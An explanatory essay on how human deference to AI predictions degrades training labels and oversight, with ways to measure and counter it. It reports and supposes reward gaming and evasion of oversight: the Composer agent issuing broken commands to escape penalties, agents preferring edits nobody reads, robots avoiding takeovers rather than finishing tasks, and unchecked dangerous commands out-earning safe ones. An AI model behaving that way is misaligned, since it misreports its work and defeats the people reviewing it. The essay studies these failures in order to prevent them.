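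A new group of 50 people then answered each set, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They switched on 33% of the sets where the network disagreed. People who saw another person's answers switched on 11%, and people who saw no second answer changed their minds on 4%. Much of the difference came from being told that the answers were an AI's. When the researchers presented human answers as an AI's, people switched on 32% of disagreements.

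The answers people gave before seeing the network's also drifted. They chose "sad" on 49.9% of sets before working with the network and on 61.4% in the last block of the 300 trials, about three quarters of the way to the network's 65%. If a developer retrained after each such session, the earlier formula with d = 0.33 and k = 0.75 would give the first model a weight of 0.53 in the final answer, so more than half of its bias would become permanent even though people overruled it in two thirds of disagreements.

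That is probably an extreme case, since the faces were ambiguous and nobody told participants the right answers. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots went to the right. After 30 trials with an algorithm that guessed about 25 percentage points too high, their own estimates were only 2 points higher than before. In a follow-up with five blocks of trials, participants' bias averaged 5 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, so exposure can also improve independent judgement. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had equally large effects, so asking annotators whether a model sways them is a poor test of its influence.

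Evidence from professionals is thinner and mixed. In colonoscopy, software can highlight possible polyps on the doctor's screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in colonoscopies they did without it. The comparison covered 1,443 procedures but was not randomised, so the season or a different mix of patients could explain some or all of the drop.

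*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before, during and after they used the software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The rate for the seven inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. It was 36.3% after the software was removed, which was not clearly different from their starting rate after adjusting for differences between patients.

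The Norwegian trial was not randomised either, and it used a different measure. Its estimate for experienced doctors is still precise enough to make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely in that group. But the software had not measurably helped these doctors while they had it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

Losing skill is also different from drifting towards the model. A doctor who searches less carefully may miss polyps that the software would have found, which makes *h* less accurate without bringing it closer to *m*. The doctor's blind labels would still differ from the model's, but more of the differences would be the doctor's mistakes.

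### People also reject good advice

The opposite tendency, called *algorithm aversion*, is to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the algorithm is more reliable. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, only 21% of participants accepted a correct suggestion that required knowing the difference between two ways of accounting for purchased electricity to recognise as correct. Rosbach and colleagues also thought their experts seemed reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their earlier estimate, whether or not the advice was right.

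Rejecting a correct suggestion replaces a right label with a wrong one, so a low deference rate doesn't guarantee good training data. The 79% who rejected the correct emissions figure probably shared a misunderstanding, so collecting more labels would not average out the error.

Training may help people avoid both errors. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. The academy teaches cadets about AI and high-stakes decisions, but they also differ from the public in other ways, and the researchers say they cannot prove that the teaching was responsible.

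### How close is this to full deference?

On the scale of *d*, the results are roughly as follows.

| Task | Study | Implied deference rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting a wrong digit in a table | Beck and colleagues | at most 0.18 |
| Judging faces seen for half a second | Glickman and Sharot | about 0.3 |
| Estimating the share of tumour cells | Rosbach and colleagues | probably below 0.44, mostly as partial shifts |
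| Choosing themes for a conversation | *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* | 0.24 to 0.68 |

None of these deference levels is close to 1. Even if deference were 0.5 in every case, retraining would soon remove most of a model's error, provided people's own judgement didn't change. People deferred least where they could see the mistake by looking at the table, an easy check like the one the knapsack players had. They probably deferred most on the conversation themes, where a suggestion only had to be plausible.

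Average rates understate the problem when reviewers can't recognise a mistake. Participants accepted 69% of the emissions figures that broke the task's rules. A model trained on those labels would keep most of these errors, even though few participants seem to have deferred.

Routine work may also produce more deference than these experiments did. Four of the seven scored suggestions in the emissions task were wrong, which gave people good reason to keep checking. Clinicians reading films with a model that errs on one in fifty have much less reason to check. If automation bias grows with reliability, as Lyell and Coiera's review suggests, *d* could rise as the model improves, and reviewers would then correct a smaller share of the remaining errors. None of these experiments followed people reviewing a highly reliable model for months, so they cannot rule out rates near 1 in such jobs. Near-full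 deference is most likely where the model is usually right, checking is slow and reviewers never learn the true answer.

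## What happens when acceptance or silence counts as the reward?

Annotators in the experiments above had to give an answer. Many robots and coding agents instead learn from a person who watches and acts only to object. The training program treats the absence of an objection as a good sign, so a supervisor can defer by doing nothing.

### Two attempts, two supervisors

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained robots on this signal in *RLIF*. A person watches the robot and can take over the controls at any time. The step just before a takeover earns −1, and every other step earns 0. People can often spot a mistake they could not correct well. For example, a safety driver might slam on the brakes just before a collision. Braking that late is not good driving, but its timing shows that the car should have avoided the situation.

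Suppose a robot has to fit a peg into a hole. In a good attempt, it lines up the peg and inserts it at the fifth step. In a bad one, it jams the peg against the rim at the third step and keeps pushing.

| | Attentive supervisor | Supervisor who never steps in |
|---|---|---|
| Good attempt | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Bad attempt | 0, 0, −1, then a takeover | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The algorithm passes the penalty back to earlier steps, reducing it by 1% per step. With the attentive supervisor, the bad attempt is worth −0.98 from its first step and the good one 0. With the other supervisor, both are worth 0, so the reward doesn't favour inserting the peg over jamming it. Training might even make the robot worse, because RLIF's algorithm builds on soft actor-critic, which also favours varied actions and would probably push the robot towards random movement when all other rewards are equal.

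Luo and colleagues model an attentive supervisor who steps in with probability 0.95 when the robot's action is clearly worse than the supervisor's own would be, and 0.05 otherwise. If the supervisor defers on a share *d* of steps by not looking, both probabilities are multiplied by 1 − *d*, and the gap between them falls from 0.9 to 0.9(1 − *d*). As with an agreement reward, this holds only if the supervisor looks equally often at good and bad actions.

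The paper tested simulated supervisors who stepped in at random, though not one who defers. When a poor expert took over, a simulated walking robot scored 103 with informative timing and 19 with random timing, on a scale where 100 is a reference expert's score. With a very good expert, the scores were 109 and 107. The good expert's actions probably made up for the random timing, since steps under the expert's control earn 0 while the robot's own steps sometimes earn −1. A silent supervisor never takes over, so the robot gets neither useful timing nor good actions to learn from.

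When real people were paying attention, the method took 20 minutes to train a robot arm to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. The arm then succeeded in all 20 test trials.

### What silence can mean

Suppose half of a robot's actions are bad. If an attentive supervisor stays silent, the chance that the action was bad is only 5%. If the supervisor looks at a tenth of the steps, that chance is 48%, so silence is almost no evidence that the action was good. Inattention also makes takeovers rarer, but 95% of the actions that provoke one are still bad.

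Silence can also mean that the supervisor noticed too late. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. The peg-inserting robot received ten commands a second and had at most five seconds per attempt, so an error of that size could put the penalty 33 steps away from the mistake.

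One response is to penalise several steps before each takeover, with the largest penalty on the last. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) report in *Res-HIL* that this made training substantially more efficient. It helps when the supervisor reacts slightly late, but not when the supervisor never reacts.

GAINS handles inconsistent timing differently. Most such algorithms estimate the average future reward of an action, which hides the difference between an action that is always mediocre and one that usually succeeds but sometimes leads to a takeover. GAINS estimates the whole distribution of future rewards, then picks, from several candidate actions, the one whose worse outcomes are least bad. The robot also receives a reward of +10 for completing the task. In simulation, GAINS reached 94% success at arranging boxes, which Zhang and colleagues report as a 44% improvement over RLIF. On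 two real tasks, it passed 90% success within an hour.

The operators in these tests were active, and the method would not detect an inactive one. The robot becomes cautious when the estimated distribution is wide, which happens if a supervisor steps in at varying moments. A supervisor who always misses the same mistake produces a narrow distribution, so the method gives the robot no reason for caution.

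Trust is a further reason for silence. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to step in. A supervisor usually has to decide before seeing what the robot will do next, so the decision depends on what they expect. In the model, the probability of stepping in is

Φ(value of the person's own action − expected value of the robot's action − c),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *c* is the effort of taking over. Suppose c = 1. A supervisor who expects the robot's action to be 2 units worse than their own steps in with probability Φ(1), or 84%. One who expects it to be just as good steps in with probability Φ(−1), or 16%. The robot's actual next action does not enter the formula, so silence is evidence about the supervisor's expectations.

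The program jointly trains two networks, one for the robot's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and one that estimates what the supervisor expects the robot to do. It adjusts them to predict both when the person took over and which corrections they made, so steps without a takeover also contribute. After four rounds of three attempts each, a real robot learned to put a block through a matching hole with 80% success, while the imitation methods used for comparison barely improved. In a study with ten people, the model also predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network.

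Those participants had control for roughly 30–40% of the time, so they were hardly deferring. The simulated supervisors followed MILE's own formula, so the simulation results show that the method works when its model of people is right. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that this model assumes people have accurate expectations of the robot, which isn't true of a supervisor who trusts the robot too much.

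The developer also sets c by hand. If the person has stopped watching, c should be very large, so that the model predicts silence whatever the robot does and correctly learns nothing from it. If c is instead set for an attentive person, the model treats that silence as approval of the robot's current behaviour.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked such assumptions against about 200,000 steps of data from eight people supervising simulated robots. The quality of the robot's latest action was nearly the same whether or not people stepped in. The difference was that progress had stalled over the steps before a takeover. This contradicts the supervisor model in RLIF, where people react to single bad actions. A rule based on stalled progress predicted takeovers better, but only 17.5% of the takeovers it predicted happened, and it missed about 39% of the real ones, so most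 of what makes a person step in at a given moment is still unexplained.

The corrections were unreliable too. In 30% of takeovers, the person moved the robot further from the goal. Q-OIL therefore uses corrections as hints about what to try, adding a small bonus to the actions a person takes while in control. An ordinary algorithm would pass this bonus back to earlier steps and teach the robot to get into trouble so that someone would help. To prevent this, Q-OIL values everything after the current step using a second estimate of future reward that counts only success at the task.

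A two-armed robot trained with Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts, while the same training without the bonus never succeeded. On a pouring task, the success rates were 70% with Q-OIL and 30% without the bonus, from only ten attempts each. These participants also knew how to operate robots and had instructions to step in.

None of the four methods was therefore tested with supervisors who defer, but their rewards imply what would happen if nobody ever stepped in.

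| Method | Use of a takeover | What is left if nobody steps in |
|---|---|---|
| RLIF | Penalty on the step before | Nothing, since every attempt earns 0 |
| MILE | Evidence about the person's expectations, plus a correction to imitate | Apparent approval, unless the developer raises c |
| GAINS | Penalty on the step before | The reward for success |
| Q-OIL | Bonus for the person's actions | The reward for success |

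### When accepting is a keystroke

With code completion, silence usually counts as rejection, because the programmer has to press Tab to accept a suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds or makes another edit. A suggestion can therefore be recorded as rejected when the programmer only stopped to answer the phone.

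Cursor's example reward for its Tab model is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion with probability p of being accepted therefore earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, on average, so the model should show it only when p is above 25%.

Now suppose users accept a share d of suggestions without reading them, and accept a suggestion they do read with probability q. The overall chance of acceptance is then p = d + (1 − d)q. At d = 0.1, the model should show any suggestion with q above 17%. Once d passes 0.25, it should show every suggestion, including those that no reader would accept. A modest amount of automatic acceptance therefore removes the incentive to withhold bad suggestions long before they earn the same reward as good ones.

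RLinf-style inattention has the opposite effect. If users miss half of all suggestions and each miss counts as a rejection, the model should make a suggestion only when q is above 50%.

Cursor's users evidently do reject suggestions. Jackson and colleagues report that the retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. That works out to about 1% more accepted suggestions than before, so the model seems mainly to have dropped suggestions that people would have rejected. Unwanted code appears at the cursor, where it is hard to ignore, so users probably rarely accept suggestions automatically.

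A coding agent may change many files while the user does something else. Jackson and colleagues studied Cursor's agent, Composer, and measured a 2.28% increase in edits that stayed in the codebase and a 3.13% fall in dissatisfied follow-up messages. Both results partly measure silence. An edit may survive because it is good or because nobody has opened the file, although users often notice bad code later, when it breaks something.

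### Approving without reading

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so d could be well below 0.97. The approval rate is compatible with no deference if careful readers would refuse 3% of the requests, but d would be one half if they would refuse 6%.

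Tests with commands that people ought to refuse are more informative. According to Hyrax, a website for software developers, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If everyone who read such a command would have refused it, d rose from 0.83 to 0.95. These values of d are upper limits, since some testers may have read a command without seeing the danger. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual review with an automatic classifier, which caught 89%. Even so, deference appears to be far higher here than in the labelling experiments. This is consistent with the "approval fatigue" that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

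Suppose a developer gave an agent a reward of 1 for each approved command. (Nothing in these reports indicates that Anthropic trains on approvals this way.) If users approved every safe command, a safe command would always earn 1, while a dangerous one would earn 0.83 on average early in a session and 0.95 after 50 requests. If the agent also got a bonus of 0.1 for finishing quickly, and only the dangerous command was quick, the dangerous command would average 0.93 early on and 1.05 after 50 requests, when it would earn more than the safe one. The bonus creates the preference for the dangerous command, but tired users no longer reject that command often enough to offset the bonus.

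The same people can be much more selective about other decisions. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Some rejections are surely matters of taste, but a reward based on plans would reflect more human judgement than one based on individual commands.

Users who switch on automatic approval may still be watching. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users give it more freedom. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt more often, although The Decoder describes that difference as small. Some of them seem to have stopped approving each step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. Their silence would then carry some information, but a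 log of approvals cannot distinguish them from users who have stopped watching.

### Taking silence out of the reward

The most direct remedy is a task reward that does not depend on the supervisor. If the robot gets +10 for putting a peg in its hole, the good attempt scores higher than the bad one even when nobody is watching. Zhang and colleagues ran RLIF with and without such a reward on a cabinet-opening task. Both versions did about equally well for the first 3,000 training steps, but then the version without the task reward quickly got worse, apparently because the robot was learning to avoid takeovers rather than to open the cabinet. The supervisor was active in this experiment, so the task reward is useful even without deference.

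A reward for task success covers only what the developer can measure. A robot may insert the peg but scratch the board, and a program may pass its tests but delete a user's files. Human supervisors are there partly to catch such problems. In some systems the operator also decides whether the task succeeded, so this reward depends on the operator's judgment as much as the reward for acceptance or silence does.

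A learner's success can also be due to the help it receives. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses automatic controllers to assist a robot while it learns, and regularly withholds this help for a short period to test how far the robot gets without it. Counting every assisted success as the robot's own would have hidden what it still could not do alone.

A developer can also record whether the person looked at the output, for example by logging whether a user opened the changed file and for how long. Suppose users open 80% of an agent's long edits and 5% of its short ones, and accept 60% of the edits they read, whether long or short. If unread edits count as accepted, long edits earn an average reward of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 and short ones earn 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.98. The agent would learn to write short edits because users rarely read them, even though they are no better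 than long ones. Treating unread edits as missing data gives both kinds their true score of 0.60.

The log is only a proxy for checking, because people can open a file without checking it. Most of the participants who accepted emissions figures that broke the rules had looked at them. People also choose what to read, and if they open the short edits that look suspicious, the ones they read will be worse than average and 0.60 will be too low.

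Leaving out cases with missing feedback also gives the model an incentive to produce them when it is likely to fail. Cursor's developers originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Similarly, if unread edits are dropped from training, an agent can avoid a penalty on a task it is likely to fail by making an edit that nobody will open. Cursor fixed its problem by counting every broken command as a failure. Doing the same with unread edits would penalize good work, because most of them are probably fine.

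A better solution is to weight each edit that users open by how rarely they open edits of that kind. If they open one in 20 short edits and four in five long ones, each opened short edit counts 20 times and each opened long edit counts 1.25 times. On average, this restores the unread cases to their proper share, so the model no longer gains reward by hiding a failure. The estimates become noisier, because a few readings stand in for many. Every kind of edit must also have some chance of being read, and the developer must know that chance. Users' habits don't guarantee either condition, but the developer can ensure both by picking cases for review at random.

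A developer with no record of the supervisor's attention can still use the objections and ignore the silence, since a takeover means much the same however rarely the supervisor looks. HG-DAgger, an older method that Luo and colleagues used for comparison, trains a robot to imitate only what people do when they take over, so the robot learns their mistakes too. On a pen-turning task with a simulated expert who succeeded about 10% of the time, HG-DAgger reached a 29% success rate, while RLIF with informative timing reached 64%.

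## How can one tell that labels no longer carry human judgement?

Suppose the clinic's stored readings match the model's marks on 94% of X-rays this year, up from 85% last year. This could happen in two ways, and the stored labels would look the same in both. The model may have improved, so that readers who judge every X-ray themselves now agree with it on 94% of them. Or readers may defer to the model on 80% of X-rays and judge the rest themselves, agreeing with it on 70% of those, which also gives 94% (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94).

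Higher agreement can also be harmless. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), annotators analysed the grammar of sentences either from scratch or by correcting a draft from a parser, a program that analyses grammar automatically. Correcting drafts raised agreement between annotators without lowering measured quality, and working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long. To interpret a rise in agreement, a developer has to find out what people would have decided without the draft.

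### Hiding the prediction at random

The clinic can hide the model's mark on a random sample of films while the software still records what it would have shown. Let *g* be the share of readings that match the mark when it is hidden, and *s* the share when it is shown. Random choice makes the two sets of films alike on average, so under the coin-toss model

s = d + (1 − d)g, which gives d = (s − g)/(1 − g).

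With g = 0.70 and s = 0.94, d is 0.24/0.30 = 0.8. Readers working on their own would dispute 30 of every 100 marks, but they dispute only 6 when they can see the marks.

The clinic doesn't need to hide many marks. With 10,000 shown and 200 hidden, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.02. The estimate becomes less precise as the model improves, because it depends on cases where independent readers disagree with the model. If they matched the model on 98% of films, the 200 hidden cases would contain only about four disagreements, and the standard error at d = 0.8 would be about 0.10.

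Economists use the same formula to measure persuasion. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the persuasion rate as the share of people who act as a message urges, among those who would not have done so without it. They show that the formula gives this rate if exposure is random and the message never deters anyone who would have acted without it. Readers do sometimes react against a model. If seeing the mark made them reject it on 5% of the films where they would otherwise have agreed, *s* would fall to 0.905 and the estimate to 0.68, even though they still adopted 80% of the marks they would otherwise have disputed.

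In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned trained students to label the grammar of 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student worked from scratch and another reviewed the result, while two more each corrected the output of a different program. One program's part-of-speech tags, such as "noun" or "verb", matched 95.3% of the labels that began with a human and 97.6% of those that began with its own output, so the formula gives d = 0.49. For the links between words, the figures were 82.3% and 89.2%, or d = 0.39. Reviewers left many of the program's choices in place even though they had to delete a symbol on every line to approve it, a step meant to prevent passive approval. The experiment only approximates the coin toss, because the labels that began with a human had also passed through a reviewer who saw someone else's answer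 first.

### When the estimate misleads

The formula measures how often people adopt predictions they would otherwise dispute, but not whether they adopt the right ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the two. It defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. It measures how well people tell good advice from bad by comparing them with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often, but always in the cases where the AI has the greatest advantage.

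Suppose the model is right on 24 of the 30 films that readers would dispute. A discerning reader accepts those 24 marks and corrects the other 6. A reader who accepts 24 at random will accept about 5 wrong marks and reject about 5 right ones, on average. The estimate is 0.8 for both readers, but the discerning reader's labels contain every correction the model needed. A high *d* is therefore a reason to check a sample of disputed films against the truth, but it doesn't by itself prove that the labels are worthless.

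Readers may also defer more to one kind of mark than the other, which the clinic can detect by calculating *d* separately for each. In the earlier example of selective deference, agreement would be 0.80 for "positive" and 0.20 for "negative" with the marks hidden, and 0.84 and 0.92 with them shown. The formula gives the true deference rates of 0.2 and 0.9. If the model showed both marks equally often, the pooled estimate would be 0.76, higher than the simple average of 0.55, because most disputes concern negative marks.

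Hiding the mark can change how hard people work. If readers concentrate more without it, and that raises *g* from 0.70 to 0.80, the estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.7. If they resent the extra work and guess, so that *g* drops to 0.60, the estimate rises to 0.85. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) describes a small test in which two annotators corrected a language model's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 texts, with 70–80% agreement. When the researchers removed the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. The annotators may rarely have deferred, or the extra effort may have brought them closer to the model's answers. The researchers showed the labels again for the next 160 texts.

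Long exposure is harder to deal with. Wang and Baiocchi show that randomising case by case gives a biased estimate of a tool's effect when people adapt to the tool. Someone who sees half of the marks may never form the habits of someone who sees all of them. Hiding only 2% of the marks keeps the work close to normal, but the formula can then give the right *d* without showing that readers' own judgement has drifted towards the model.

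### Planted errors

One can also show people deliberately wrong predictions and count how many they catch. In the coin-toss model, the catch rate is (1 − d)q, where *q* is the share of people who would get the case right without help. Suppose the clinic puts wrong marks on 100 films with known answers. Readers correct 16 of them, while readers who see the same films unmarked get 80 right. Then d = 1 − 0.16/0.80 = 0.8. Without the unaided figure, a 16% catch rate could just mean that the films were difficult. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on using AI to build and test software, recommends measuring both how many planted faults reviewers catch without help and how their catch rate changes over time.

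*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that airports have used for years to insert pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who catch too few planted threats to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. Screeners at the airport in the study caught 88% of the planted threats.

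That figure may make screeners look better than they are. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the planted images, and their ratings implied that 34% of such images had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats placed among loose items in a tray and 8% for those inside bags. Screeners who learn to recognise the fakes can score well while missing real weapons. The airport rate also measures vigilance more than deference, because no software has told the screener that the bag is safe.

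A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues came closer to the clinic's problem. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the study, in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-written replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the replies contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts without edits, and 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately. If both ranges are per draft, between four and eight doctors edited each faulty reply but left the error in, so they had not simply deferred to the AI. Three quarters of the participants considered the drafts safe.

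The result of such a test depends on which errors the tester plants. Participants in the emissions experiment caught most wrong digits but missed most errors that broke the task's rules, so a test made up of wrong digits would have been falsely reassuring. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) had this problem when it planted 100 errors in ten research papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so basic that the models caught them at once. Creating harder errors often required deleting something, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. For the clinic, the most realistic errors to plant are probably the model's own past mistakes that a biopsy or later scan has exposed.

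The test needs correct marks with known answers as well as planted errors, so that it also measures false alarms. Otherwise, a reader who rejected every mark would catch every planted error and get a perfect score. The procedure in *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) is to establish the answer independently, keep a verified version, and then introduce a single known error into a copy.

Each planted case takes up a reader's time and can do harm if it is mistaken for a real one. A false "negative" on a current patient's film could delay treatment, so the clinic should use archived films or reveal the right answer before anyone acts on the reading. The planted cases must also stay out of the training data. Otherwise, if readers correct 16 of 100 wrong marks, the other 84 would enter the database as human-confirmed labels, and an agreement reward would count them as successes. Every record therefore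 needs a flag that survives copying and merging. Even a large agency can fail at this kind of record-keeping. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2016 that some airports' results were not reaching the national database because of incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploading.

People may also become more careful when they know that some cases are traps. This could help, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* raises the possibility that planted threats directly improve the detection of rare targets. But the catch rate is then measured on readers who expect traps, so it is weak evidence about readers in a clinic that doesn't plant traps.

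### Weaker signs

Most developers have only their ordinary logs, where the most useful sign is an override rate of zero. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* concludes that an operator is not reviewing if they never override a machine known to make errors. If a model errs on 5% of films, a reader who corrected every error would have only about a 5% chance of leaving 60 films in a row unchanged. Other rates are harder to interpret, since a reader who overrules 5% of the marks may be overruling the wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, makes the same criticism of two common measures, how often people agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer.

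Time per item is an even weaker sign. Faster work is ambiguous, as with the model-drafted image masks, and people may slow down and still defer, as the annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who reviewed AI agents' work with a new interface found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Even a very quick answer can be a real judgement. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), students labelling knee X-rays without AI took under three seconds on 19% of them, and these were disproportionately easy cases.

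Agreement between annotators is misleading if they all saw the same suggestion. Suppose two readers would agree with each other on 75% of films without help, and each would agree with the model on 70%. If each independently defers to the model on 80% of films, both defer on 64%, only one defers on 32%, and neither defers on 4%. They will then agree on 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.70 + 0.04 × 0.75, or 89%. Berzak and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which annotators agreed on 92.8% of part-of-speech tags when working from scratch and 96.5% when correcting a program's output.

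The best everyday measure is to ask people for an answer, show them the prediction and let them revise. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did this. It gives the developer an estimate of *h* for each case, whereas hiding predictions at random gives only an average. However, some people would change their answers on a second look even without a prediction, as a few did in the experiment with sad and happy faces. People may also defend an answer they have already given, so the measured deference is probably lower than in a clinic where the mark appears first.

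### Choosing the reference standard

To know whether people followed good or bad advice, a developer needs a reference standard. Assisted labels make a poor one, as GPT-4's inflated scores on the conversation themes showed. The experiment by Berzak and colleagues shows that assisted labels can also change which of two models appears better. The table gives the percentage of word links that each of their two parsers, Turbo and RBG, got right according to three sets of labels for the same sentences.

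| Origin of the reference labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human work, reviewed | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output, corrected | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output, corrected | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers scored equally well on the human-based labels, but each scored about four points higher than the other on labels that people had made starting from its output. Each also scored higher on labels based on the other's output than on the human-based ones, so using a different model to draft the reference doesn't remove the bias. A fifth student, who did not know where the labels came from, ranked the alternatives wherever they differed. The human-based part-of-speech tag ranked above the one based on Turbo's output in 64% of disagreements. This result conflicts with the finding in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* that drafts did no harm, so a developer can't assume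 either result for a new task.

### Fifty knee X-rays

Labels made without the model can be unreliable too. Baltay and colleagues asked 51 Hungarian high-school students, none with medical training, to judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. The students labelled the images once alone and once with a neural network's help, in random order and 28 days apart. Another 17 missed the second session. In the assisted session, students answered first, then saw the network's answer, a certainty score and a heatmap, and could change their own answer.

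The network had learned from the labels of the public repository that supplied the images. The researchers picked the 50 images so that the network matched the repository's label on exactly 35, which made it believable but often wrong.

AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the repository's labels, a significant difference (p = 0.002). A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images from 0 to 4 without seeing the earlier labels or anyone's answers. After discussing their disagreements, they put 23 images in grade 1, which is too ambiguous to count as positive or negative. On the other 27, AI help raised accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.178). Two secondary tests on these images narrowly reached significance, so a small benefit remains plausible. Of these 27 images, 21 were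 positive, so a student who always answered "positive" would have scored 77.8%.

The choice of images mattered more than the relabelling, so the result does not show that better labels exposed a false benefit. On the same 27 images, the repository's own labels gave a similar gain, which was also not significant. The clear improvement came from the 23 ambiguous images, where 116 revised answers moved to the repository's label and 26 moved away from it. When the researchers kept all 50 images and counted the ambiguous ones as either all negative or all positive, the gain was not significant in either case.

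The measured rate of *over-reliance*, meaning agreement with a wrong answer from the network, fell from 15.6% to 7.8% when the same student answers were scored with the panel's labels instead of the repository's. Leaving out the ambiguous images lowered it to 11.4%, and relabelling five of the others from negative to positive accounted for the rest of the drop. The network had classified three of those five as positive, so 101 answers that had counted as over-reliance now counted as sensible agreement. On the other two, 51 answers changed from sensible agreement to over-reliance.

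The panel's labels are not obviously closer to the truth than the repository's. Its members' independent grades had a kappa of 0.18, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For positive versus negative alone, kappa was 0.38. Members were usually within one grade of each other, but in discussion they sometimes gave different final grades to images with identical initial ratings. They also graded more severely than the repository on average, so they may have been applying a stricter standard rather than correcting mistakes. Baltay and colleagues claim only that the conclusions changed with the standard.

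The study can't show how clinicians would behave with a better model, and 27 images is a small sample. The researchers also didn't retrain anything on the students' answers. They had reason to suspect that a network trained on the repository's labels would repeat the repository's mistakes, but they found no sign of it. The network's answer matched the repository's label on 17 of the 28 images where the panel disagreed with that label, and on 18 of the other 22.

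Deference can be estimated without choosing between the standards, because it depends only on the students' answers and the network's. If every revision was towards the network, the published counts imply that students adopted its answer in about 22% of initial disagreements, both on the 27 images that the panel could classify and on the 23 that it could not. Their first answers were as accurate as their answers in the session without AI (60.4% in both, by the repository's labels), so expecting help doesn't seem to have made them careless.

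## How can labels be kept independent of the prediction?

When a clinic hides its model's mark on a few randomly chosen films to measure deference, it also gets labels it can train on. The readers of those films had no mark to defer to, so their labels reflect their own judgement even if all the other labels copy the model.

### Counterfactual oversight

Paul Christiano proposed *counterfactual oversight* as a way for people to supervise a system that makes far more decisions than they could ever look at. In the clinic it would work like this:

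1. The model sees a new film and predicts what a reader would call it without help.
2. Once the model has committed to its prediction, a random draw that it cannot foresee selects the film with a small probability, say 5%.
3. If the draw selects the film, a reader labels it without seeing the prediction, and the developer trains the model to match the label.
4. If not, the clinic uses the prediction and stores no label for training.

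The name comes from the unselected films, where the model predicts a reading that never takes place. Readers can label the selected films long after the clinic has acted on them, so the oversight needn't slow the clinic down. Christiano's own example used a selection probability of 0.001%.

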